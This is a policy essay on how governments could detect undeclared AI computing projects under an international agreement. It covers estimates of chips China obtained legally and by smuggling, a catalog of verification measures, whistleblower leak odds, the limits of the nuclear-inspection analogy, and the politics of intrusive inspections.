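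Outsiders know much more about legal chip sales than about smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at over 460,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The top of this range is only 1.4 times the bottom, compared with 5.5 times for smuggled chips. The suppliers are public companies whose filings make the purchases fairly easy to estimate. Supplier records are therefore a good way to count chips that have not been diverted.

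Epoch's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is larger than the number in the scenario's hidden project. But smuggled chips are weak evidence that such a project exists, because Chinese companies and universities want advanced chips for ordinary work, and smuggling would be common with or without a hidden project. Germany's seizure of Belgian uranium was weak evidence of a bomb program for the same reason.

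The smuggling figures are more useful for checking the AI Futures range. The nearly 300,000 documented chips alone would be 0.15% of the scenario's total in 2029, and smuggling could continue until then. China could therefore end up with as little as 0.1%, the bottom of the range, only if inspectors recovered many of these chips or they wore out. An agreement would make recovery easier, because China would have promised to declare its chips, whereas it never accepted the American export rules.

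### Which measures could find an unknown project

Scher catalogs 28 measures for verifying limits on AI research and judges that this research looks harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programs. Its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and small-scale research on algorithms needs few of either. He divides the measures into four groups, which differ in how much they would help against a project that nobody has declared:

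| Group | Number of measures | Examples | Use against an undeclared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews | Could reveal it |
| Monitoring declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated checks of code | Little direct use |
| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Reviews of training runs | Could stop it from using monitored data centers |
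| Preventing the spread of AI technology | 3 | Protecting advanced models and methods | Could delay it |

Most of the catalog covers people and chips that inspectors already know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find covert projects. The exposure of Biopreparat supports this view, since outsiders could learn little from its buildings until a defector explained them.

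He suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. An American program for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Reporting a state secret is far more dangerous than reporting fraud, so the same sums might attract fewer people. But even a modest response could matter. For a hidden project with 1,000 insiders, the simple leak model gives a 12% chance of a disclosure within ten years if insiders leak at the rate of the five known Manhattan Project spies, 1 in 75,000 per person per year. If rewards raised the rate to 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 63%.

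AI could again reduce the chance of finding a covert state project by replacing insiders who might reveal it, as it could at companies. Scher expects that once AI can do the research itself, a secret project will need only computing power, so outsiders would have to rely more on finding its data centers.

Governments can gather intelligence without an agreement. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing. This seems sensible even if the goal is an agreement, since negotiators would need to know what they could check without China's help.

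### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear weapons program has to make or obtain weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, which have few other uses. AI has no equivalent material. AI chips are dual-use, and millions of them do ordinary commercial work, so finding many of them doesn't show what they are for. An AI developer also doesn't have to carry out anything like a nuclear test. Outsiders can test released models for unexplained improvements, but they can't test one that is kept secret.

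AI is also much easier to copy. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still had to wait years for plutonium. A state that stole a finished AI model could run it once it had enough chips. Inspectors who looked only for the huge computing runs that train models would miss a project that started with a stolen model.

The amount of computing a dangerous project would need is changing faster than any other part of the problem. Alexander warns that a system that takes a city-sized data center to train today may later need only the hardware of a university laboratory. If the computing required halved every year, a project that initially needed 500,000 chips would need fewer than 500 after ten years. Although investigators would have had longer to find the project by then, it would also be easier to hide. Monitoring that worked well at the start of an agreement could become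 useless even if the state hid its work no more carefully than before.

For now, large-scale computing needs buildings, power and suppliers. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a project with 500,000 of them would draw about 350 megawatts, not counting cooling. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, but even at a tenth of that figure, the project would use 175 times as much power as a centrifuge plant with 1,000 machines. Advanced chips also come from a handful of factories, whereas Kemp concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge on its own.

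A hidden project of the size in the scenario should therefore be easier to find than a small centrifuge plant. Its electricity use alone would not identify it, because the existing grid could supply it. Vannevar Bush had the same problem when he looked for a German bomb plant, and China has far more electricity than Germany had. Analysts would need to combine power use with chip records, photographs or a human source. Scher's pessimism is more convincing for projects of a few thousand chips. Such projects would matter mainly if algorithms improved enough to make them dangerous.

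### Why governments may refuse better inspections

More inspections would improve the chance of finding a hidden project but would also expose the host's other secrets. Daley (2026) illustrates this in *Proving the Negative* with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered three. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

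The difference between three and seven inspections a year was more important than it looks. Suppose that 50 suspicious tremors a year included one secret test, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 6% chance of catching the test, and seven a 14% chance. Over ten years with one test a year, the chances of catching at least one would be 46% and 78%. But the four extra inspections a year would also give foreign officials 40 more opportunities to spy over that decade.

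Daley expects a worse version of this problem with AI. Detailed records of what a data center has done would reassure a rival, but they could also reveal commercial or military secrets. If the owner limits the records, doubts remain, and opponents of the agreement can use those doubts to demand more access. Better AI tools don't solve this, because they help inspectors find both violations and secrets in the same records. Chips that could prove how they had been used without revealing the details would help, but only in data centers that a state had declared.

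To look for undeclared data centers, inspectors would have to enter sites that the host says have nothing to do with AI, including some military ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, which the host has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power. The threat of an inspection may still deter some violations, but governments seem reluctant to demand one even when a treaty allows it.

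Daley's argument also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. A government that expected a small lead to give it a lasting monopoly would have little reason to provide that warning. Because the United States is ahead of China, it might reject inspections that China might accept.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) draw on their experience with nuclear weapons policy to argue that uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities encourages worst-case thinking, which good verification helps governments avoid. They also observe that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. Verification can reassure governments only if they accept some remaining uncertainty. An agreement that required inspectors to find every hidden chip would fail immediately, because even 0.1% of the scenario's total is 200,000 H100 equivalents.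 A government could then treat the unavoidable gap as proof of cheating, much as analysts treated missing evidence in Iraq as a sign of deception.

The IAEA has a more practical standard, which Panda and McKeon describe as the timely detection of diverted nuclear material in significant quantities. An AI agreement could similarly aim to detect any hidden project large enough to be dangerous, early enough for other governments to respond. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, while better algorithms could make ever smaller amounts of computing power dangerous. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would probably require more intrusive inspections.
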